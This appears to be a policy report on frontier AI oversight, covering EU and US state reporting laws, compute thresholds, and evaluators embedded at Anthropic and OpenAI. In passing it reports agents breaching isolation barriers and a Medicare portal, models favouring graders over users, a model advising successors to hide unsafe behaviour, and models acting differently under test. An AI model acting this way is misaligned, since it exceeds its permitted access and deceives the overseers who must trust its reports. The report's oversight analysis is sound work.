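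Rost then compared existing systems of AI oversight, with nuclear inspections included as an analogy. He rated each one as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements, including whether overseers can hold the responsible people to account, correct failures, and give those affected a way to object. The table orders the systems by how capable the AI is relative to its overseers, starting with the least capable.

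| Regime | Ratings of strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | 3 |
| AI medical devices under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| AISI's tests of frontier models | 4 |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The strain seems to grow as AI becomes more capable, but Rost warns that his comparison can't establish the cause. The voluntary commitments cover some of the most capable models, and they are also the weakest institution in the table because the developers designed them. Without that row, the numbers are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which Rost considers too little evidence even to suggest a pattern. He also devised the requirements and assigned all the ratings himself, and he wants others to repeat the exercise.

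Some of the ratings are also out of date, and one was too harsh when it was published. When Rost published his comparison in April 2026, the AI Office had not yet gained its power to demand information from developers. He also wrote that developers' voluntary commitments relied solely on self-reporting, although METR had already published its external review of Anthropic's sabotage report in March.

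Because the cause is uncertain, it is unclear how much legislatures can reduce the strain by giving regulators better powers. Better powers can reduce it if weak institutions explain most of it, but they will help less as AI improves if the capability of the models is the cause. The FDA is the best evidence that strong institutions help, because it had the least strain despite having authorised more than 1,250 AI devices. It can recall a device and agree in advance on which changes a manufacturer may make without another review. But most of those devices do one narrow task, and the FDA's reviewers can still judge for themselves how well the devices do it.

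## What current laws require, and how often

The law partly determines how far a regulator has to rely on a developer's word. By November 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had adopted laws on severe risks from frontier models, though only the European and Californian laws were in force. All four laws set deadlines for developers' reports, but only Illinois's also requires yearly independent audits of developers.

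The American laws share much of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed it closely. They mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains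 how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

In Europe, the AI Act sets general duties and a code of practice fills in the details. *Recital 115*, in the Act's preamble, tells developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, sets deadlines of two to 15 days. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

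| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report on a model | putting a model on the market, or changing it materially | releasing a new or substantially modified model | same as California | same as California |
| Renewal | every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | framework reviewed yearly | framework reviewed yearly | framework reviewed yearly |
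| Summaries of risks from internal use | no separate schedule | every three months, or on another schedule the developer chooses | every three months, or on another agreed schedule | every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | same as New York |
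| Who checks | the AI Office, at its discretion; the Code also provides for outside evaluators | no independent check required | no independent check required | an independent auditor, every year |
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

### Who decides when a change matters

The state laws require a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but none of them defines the phrase. Instead, each developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. A company could decide that connecting an existing model to the internet doesn't count, and a regulator who disagreed would have no legal definition to cite.

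The European Commission's Code is more specific. Further training, access to additional tools and more computing power per answer can all require a developer to update its report, as can serious incidents, near misses and better testing methods. If the developer deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the change. Other updates are due within "a reasonable amount of time".

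The six-month rule applies only to a developer's most capable models on the market, and the developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one is less than a month from release. A company that releases models as often as OpenAI would seldom reach a six-month deadline, because each new model needs its own report. The rule mainly affects developers that keep the same model as their most capable one for a long time while improving the tools around it.

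The state laws' quarterly summaries are the only scheduled reports in the table that deal specifically with internal use, but developers can easily weaken them. A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the summary can be only as recent and thorough as the assessments the developer chooses to make. In California, the developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the state in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

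### Which incidents count

The American laws define a critical safety incident narrowly, which limits what the seemingly strict incident deadlines cover. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which normally means dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The remaining category has no minimum harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

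Most of the incidents of 2026 don't fit this definition well. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, but nobody was hurt, so the company probably had no duty to tell California unless the agent had also deceived it in a dangerous way. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. The agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them from one another, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. Lawyers could still argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

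The Code covers such cases better, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the five-day limit had applied to a breach in Australia, a regulator would have heard by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's and Illinois' 72 hours begin once it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone its report until it has finished investigating. The Code's deadlines begin when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and also apply when it has good reason to suspect this. To help signatories notice incidents sooner, the Code requires them to monitor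 media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

An early report under any of these laws may contain little information. The state laws require the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The Code requires more, including the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must also send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

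### One model change under four sets of rules

Suppose that all four sets of rules are fully in force, and that a large developer that has signed the Code gives its best model further training and an internet connection. These events follow:

- On day 0, the developer's own staff start using the new version. The developer sent its last quarterly summaries to the states the day before.
- On day 20, an agent running on the new version breaks into another company's server. Nobody is hurt.
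- On day 40, the developer notices the break-in.
- On day 60, it releases the new version to customers.

Suppose also that the developer hires Illinois auditors once a year, that each audit takes 90 days and covers only what happened before it started, and that the most recent audit started the day before the change.

| | Regulator learns of the new version | Regulator learns of the break-in | Independent check |
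|---|---|---|---|
| EU | about day 67, or day 45 because of the break-in | day 45 | no fixed date |
| California | day 60 | no report required | none required |
| New York | day 60 | no report required | none required |
| Illinois | day 60 | no report required | published by about day 485 |

The state regulators learn of the new version from the report the developer must publish by the time of release. The AI Office gets the updated report within five business days of the developer's final approval. That is about a week after the release if the developer gives approval at the last moment. If the office accepts an interim report first, the full one can arrive up to 15 business days later. But the office learns of the new version sooner from the incident report on the break-in, which has to identify the model involved.

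The figure for Illinois assumes that the next audit starts on day 365 and ends on day 455, and that the developer takes the full 30 days allowed to publish the results. A capability that doubles every four months would have grown about 16-fold by publication. If the change had come shortly before an audit instead of shortly after one, the wait would have been about four months.

If the developer had kept the new version for its own staff, the states would have learned of it from the quarterly summaries on about day 90, provided the developer had assessed the risks of using it. The Code sets no fixed date for that case, so the AI Office might have known of the version only because of the break-in.

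### What the Illinois auditors will check

SB 315 became law quickly, but developers don't have to hire an auditor until 2028. The Illinois Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it six days later by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July, almost 18 months before the auditor requirement begins. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, points out that the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes. Over the same period, a capability that doubles every four months would grow about 22-fold. The law also sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first results could come well after January 2028.

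Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's account, presents independent verification as the law's main advance over the rules in California, New York and the EU. That is fair, but the auditors only have to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties under the law, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. The law doesn't require them to test a model or estimate how dangerous it is.

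Auditors of this kind are well placed to find differences between what a company knew and what it published, because they can see unredacted documents and any other materials they reasonably need. An auditor could have compared Anthropic's published account of its employee survey with the actual answers and found the one it omitted. But the auditor would have had less reason to object that the survey's lowest option was too broad, since a company can follow its own framework and still measure risk badly. Compliance findings should at least stay current longer than test results, because a company's procedures usually change less often than its models.

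To protect auditors' independence, the Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It may also require auditors to read documents on its premises and limit the notes they take. The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

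The state may also see less than the auditor did. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either office asks for the full report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and information that could endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An official who doubts a redaction has to rely on the developer's description of the redacted material.

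### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The requests it sent that month were only for information.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power to test models or search developers' systems. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Fines of this size will hardly affect a frontier developer, though a public lawsuit over safety might.

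The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn little from them directly. The Office of Emergency Services has until 1 January 2027 to produce its first yearly summary, which must combine the incidents and leave out developers' names. If the summary reported eight incidents, readers couldn't tell whether they all came from one company.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect in January 2027, when a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will start to enforce it. The New York State Senate's text lets this office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, and makes large developers pay its running costs. New York can therefore respond to new evidence without passing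 another law, while California's emergency office has no comparable general power.

### Where federal rules could replace state ones

The states passed these laws while the federal government was moving toward less regulation. In January 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI innovation, as Alston & Bird notes. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will help the federal government design its policy.

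All three states have prepared for federal rules. California and New York can allow developers to meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, though developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its whole law, but only if they also require independent audits at least equivalent to its own.

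These arrangements depend on Congress leaving the states a choice. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If Congress overrode SB 315 before 2028, the Illinois audits would never begin.

### Why computing thresholds go out of date

All three state laws apply to models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train. This kind of threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. But that number is becoming a less reliable indicator of how dangerous a model is.

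According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. No research had shown that models above the threshold were especially likely to be dangerous. Most supporters saw it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and usually does better with more time. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, the similarly small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

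Thresholds can also cover too many models. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will train models with more than 10^26 operations, including many models well behind the frontier. Regulators with few technical staff would have to divide their attention among them. SB 1047's sponsors tried to avoid this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. Raising the threshold regularly would also help, but it would not cover small models that become dangerous through better training methods or more computing power per answer.

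Even counting the operations is difficult. The initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 99% of the compute. By 2025, observers thought later stages accounted for 10% to 20%. The state laws count both the original training and any later modifications. If a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and then uses another 0.2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws apply. But Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other questions that the laws leave open, such as whether to count failed training runs or the compute needed to generate training data. If two states answered differently, the same model could be a frontier model in only one of them.

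A large developer must publish risk assessments for its frontier models, but not for a small model below the threshold, even if that model is very capable. California encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require them to.

The California Legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so it required the state's Department of Technology to review them every year from January 2027 and recommend changes. The department can't make the changes itself, so an outdated threshold will stay in force until the legislature passes an amendment. New York's office will start recommending updates in 2028, and Illinois' agency will start by 2029.

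### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI. A company might come under the rules once its yearly spending on AI research, or on computing power, passed a certain amount. In the United States they expect this to cover between five and ten firms. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers in much this way, partly because risky financial products change quickly. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office, and he now works at OpenAI.)

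This would solve much of the timing problem for legislators. They may have to reconsider a threshold with each new model, but they would seldom need to change a list of regulated companies. Rules for companies can also cover risks that no description of a model would include, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a rival stealing research secrets. And they can apply during training, when Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous tendencies are likely to emerge and are hardest to detect.

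The state laws require company-wide frameworks and apply their strictest duties only to companies with high revenue. Revenue is an odd choice, because a start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing would not count as large, even if it had trained one of the world's most capable models. It would have to report critical incidents and publish some basic facts about the model on release, but it would not need a framework or an auditor. A threshold based on research spending would include it.

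Spending thresholds can also become outdated. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, a small company might train one without being covered by the rules. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and said it might need to pass another law. But growing a company takes longer than updating a model, so legislators would probably have more warning.

### General duties, and who checks them

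Another way to keep a law from becoming outdated is to make its duties general. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, and would have let the attorney general seek damages if they failed and harm followed. What counts as reasonable changes with what people know, so such a duty can change without an amendment. Before 2026, a developer might have thought it reasonable to trust that a hacking test had no internet access, but after that summer's break-ins, a court would probably expect the developer to check.

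Similarly, many of the Code's measures have to be "appropriate", which it defines partly by best practices and the state of the art. Signatories therefore have to do more as evaluators develop better tests. This is a good answer to Marchant's pacing problem, since it lets a law keep up with technology developed after it was written.

But a regulator can't tell from a general duty whether a company has fulfilled it. A developer might promise in its framework that agents in hacking tests won't be able to reach the internet. SB 53 makes it illegal to break that promise, however much the models change. To find out whether the developer has kept it, someone has to examine the test systems, and examine them again when the developer changes them. A court can do this after an accident, which may be good enough for ordinary injuries but is too late for a catastrophe.

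SB 53 relies heavily on the developer's own staff to report risks. It prohibits retaliation against employees who report serious dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another role who noticed that a test system was online might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

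The ban on false statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This is fair to developers, who might otherwise publish as little as possible. But it means that an honest mistake about risk may be legal, so regulators can continue to rely on a wrong figure even when the developer has complied with the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Rules for companies could do this for years without amendment, but checking compliance with them takes more work, because examining a whole company takes much longer than testing one model.

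## Continuous oversight by evaluators inside companies

A regulator can use a yearly audit to check whether a developer kept its promises last year. Continuous oversight means checking a model throughout its development and use, rather than only at fixed dates or before release. In autumn 2026, after Amodei had urged the industry to let outsiders in, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that evaluators would work in their offices. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic's arrangement fits that definition fairly well, but OpenAI's mostly doesn't.

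### Three meanings of the phrase

People use "continuous oversight" for more frequent checks, for automatic feeds of data to an overseer, and for overseers who work permanently on site.

More frequent testing doesn't have to follow a fixed schedule. UK AISI describes an approach in which evaluators test again when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds a significant feature such as web search, or when outside research lets users get better performance from the model. Evaluators then spend their time testing when risk has probably changed. But only the developer knows when a model still in training beats the old record, so evaluators depend on the developer to tell them.

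An automatic feed could send an overseer figures such as the number of agents running inside a company and how often monitors block them. The figures would be only minutes old, but they would be limited to what someone had decided to record.

Evaluators on site can ask why a figure changed and notice things nobody thought to record. They also don't have to negotiate access again for every check. Suppose a resident team starts a new examination every month and finishes each one in two weeks. Its latest findings would be at most about six weeks out of date. In that time, a capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 13 over the longest lag under yearly audits that take three months. A regulator benefits only if the team is free to report its findings that quickly.

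### Accounting, banks and nuclear plants

Automatic feeds have a precedent in accounting. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991) describes software developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories to audit one of the phone company's large billing systems. The software collected figures from the billing system and raised an alarm when one fell outside limits that auditors had set. Auditors could then investigate exceptions soon after they appeared, instead of searching through old records.

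In a billing system, the number of records that leave one stage should equal the number that enter the next. An AI developer could similarly compare the number of sessions its agents run with the number its monitors review. Anthropic's search of 141,006 test sessions in July 2026 missed the set that included the January break-in, and a routine comparison of the number run with the number searched might have exposed the omission immediately. Counting wouldn't reveal whether a monitor had understood what it read, which is harder to check than a phone bill because people can disagree about what an agent was trying to do.

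Bank supervision is the precedent for on-site evaluators. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal reports, question managers and can require changes. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to this practice, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On-site examiners have not always prevented large losses. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London while its main regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank.

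The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require operators to give inspectors the same access as regular employees and forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The commission also limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Even so, in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years without the operator or the inspectors recognising it.

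Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for regulators and have a legal right to be on site, whereas METR and other AI evaluators are private organisations that work inside developers by invitation. The evaluators' job is also technically harder than a nuclear inspector's in one respect, because a reactor's design changes little from year to year and engineers largely agree on how to inspect it.

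### Looking at a model before it is finished

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argued in September 2026 that outsiders who test only the final version of a model miss risks that arise during training and internal deployment.

Training can reward the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning, software or another model grades a model's attempts at a task, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions as this training went on. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

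An evaluator who has only the finished model might detect such behaviour but would struggle to find its cause. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the third checkpoint behaves well and the fourth hides its mistakes, an evaluator with access to both can examine what the developer rewarded in between.

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that the finished model may also hide the problem by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Evaluators would then need evidence from earlier in training or from ordinary internal use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

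Developers could publish this evidence themselves, but doing so would reveal much about how they train their models. Apollo Research proposes that an independent evaluator review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. But it argues that outsiders can contribute expertise in detecting scheming, which developers don't need to build products. Outsiders can also spread the cost of that expertise over several companies. That works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry.

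Apollo Research does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, but the examples support its argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious. It says outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it, and that the field is still at an early stage.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend.

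CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits to METR. UA.News instead says Anthropic can have them removed from METR's reports. The difference matters most for architecture, because a new design might make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, and METR would need to know that even if it couldn't publish the details.

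Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic seems to have made concessions to reach these terms. According to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

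Anthropic is developing three tiers of access and publication rights for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights but access like an employee's. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. For now, a favourable review from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could block publication of an unfavourable one.

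The findings METR published on 5 November, its first after the announcement, came mostly from work it had done before 15 October. Its estimate of the pace of Anthropic's research used evidence only a week old, which is the best sign so far that working inside a company can shorten the verification lag. But Anthropic's redactions left readers with little means of checking the estimate.

### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

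OpenAI had run a smaller exercise from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system it uses to monitor its internal agents. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA reports that someone accompanied them on site and that they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The two researchers found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected greater transparency in future.

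The researchers examined the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, so their evidence was 13 weeks old when the public saw the summary. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked. The company told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A permanent team could repeat its tests after a repair, whereas outside researchers have to arrange another visit or rely on the company's account.

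### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ a good deal between assessors.

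Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will test four claims:

- training did not encourage subversion
- strong tests do not provoke it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI can limit the reports to particular models and periods, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

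The restrictions on talking to staff are more serious. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer might tell Apollo that managers ignored a warning. If no document records the warning and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell the public only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

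METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. In its proposal, METR said that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

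Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its plan to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing power. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also request redactions, but the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

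Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI rather than to check its claims for the public.

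### Altman's pledge

In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the new assessments, calls the four organisations good choices and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he argues that the scheme falls well short of Altman's pledge, and he suspects OpenAI of retreating from it. He points out that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention the pledge.

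Other critics agree with him. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

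OpenAI says it gives deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. It also says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, and the planned second assessment by Transluce gives it some support, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it received.

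### What the arrangements can do about the reporting gap

The risk a developer reports can differ from the actual risk for three reasons: the risk has changed since the last report, the developer's measurements were wrong, or the developer reported something other than what it believed. The comparison below uses the arrangements' announced terms.

| Arrangement | Change since the last report | Measurement error | Difference between belief and report |
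|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | strong, since METR can follow new models before release | strong, within what six people can examine | strong, since METR can compare internal records with public reports |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | partial, for agreed models and periods | strong on subversion | weak, since OpenAI selects the staff and has to confirm what they say |
| METR at OpenAI | partial, for one training run | strong on failures that OpenAI missed | partial, through monitoring records |
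| Transluce at OpenAI | weak for the public, who get no results on internal models | strong, since this is its main subject | partial, through internal safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | partial, during training | strong, but mainly for OpenAI's benefit | weak |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | weak, since the evidence stops at 21 July | strong on monitoring | weak, since readers can't tell what OpenAI redacted |

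All of the arrangements can help a developer measure its risks more accurately. This is the easiest help for a company to accept, because it already has reasons to want better tests. A company benefits much less from letting outsiders compare its staff's private beliefs with its public statements, and OpenAI's terms are weakest there. If OpenAI's staff privately thought a risk was twice as high as the company reported, Transluce might find this in a document, but Apollo would have trouble publishing it based on an interview.

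Fixed terms also limit how much change evaluators can observe. Transluce's six weeks will end in January 2027, so a model that OpenAI finishes in February will need another visit. Transluce and Apollo will therefore provide long, well-informed inspections but not continuous oversight.

### Six people and too much material

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that access like an employee's comes with as many documents as an employee receives, and that METR's team will use most of its capacity keeping up with them. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them.

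In 2012, JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees and one on-site examiner from its main regulator for every 4,000 of them. At that ratio, a company of 24,000 would need six examiners, and Anthropic is far smaller. But agents now do much of the work at an AI developer, so headcount understates how much there is to examine. Six people each reading 50 transcripts a day would need 470 working days, or nearly two years, to read the 141,006 sessions that Anthropic searched in July.

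Evaluators can use AI to read for them, but this has worked only moderately well. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote afterwards that the investigators' AI agents often produced analysis that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

A small team can still find important faults. Two people found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. But a small team can't show that the parts it didn't examine are sound. Krell would treat the findings as those of a pilot and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. That seems right, though the shortage of qualified people will make hiring difficult.

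### Friendship and dependence

Embedded evaluators may come to like the people they assess. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and join the staff for drinks on Fridays, find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

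METR has criticised a developer it works closely with. In May 2026, it published a critical review of Anthropic's case on automated research, less than two months after reporting on its researcher's three weeks inside the company. But the researcher was there to attack the monitoring system, and METR reviewed the risk report from outside. Its later findings will better test its willingness to criticise the company, because the people who produce them will have spent months among Anthropic's staff.

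Nuclear regulators deal with this problem by moving inspectors from plant to plant. AI evaluators could also move between companies. But the Hugging Face investigators understood the attack much better after each return visit, which suggests that a newcomer would miss things an established colleague would notice. Rotation would also add to AI companies' fear that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. Giving evaluators other work for a while between companies might satisfy everyone, if there were enough evaluators. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

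Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is harder to fix than their friendships with staff. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and it can worry about that even if it has no friends at the company. Having several evaluators at each company helps, since dismissing all of them would be awkward. It also helps if each evaluator works at several companies, because no single company can then end its work.

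### What evaluators can publish

Developers have reason to redact, because the facts that explain a risk may also help a competitor build a better model. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety.

Chiodo's view is too strict, because a report without any redactions could help criminals exploit weaknesses that the developer hadn't fixed, and few developers would agree to one. It matters more whether METR can say that Anthropic removed evidence and why METR disagrees with the removal, because the public can then make some allowance for what is missing. In the METR and Redwood pilot, readers couldn't make that allowance.

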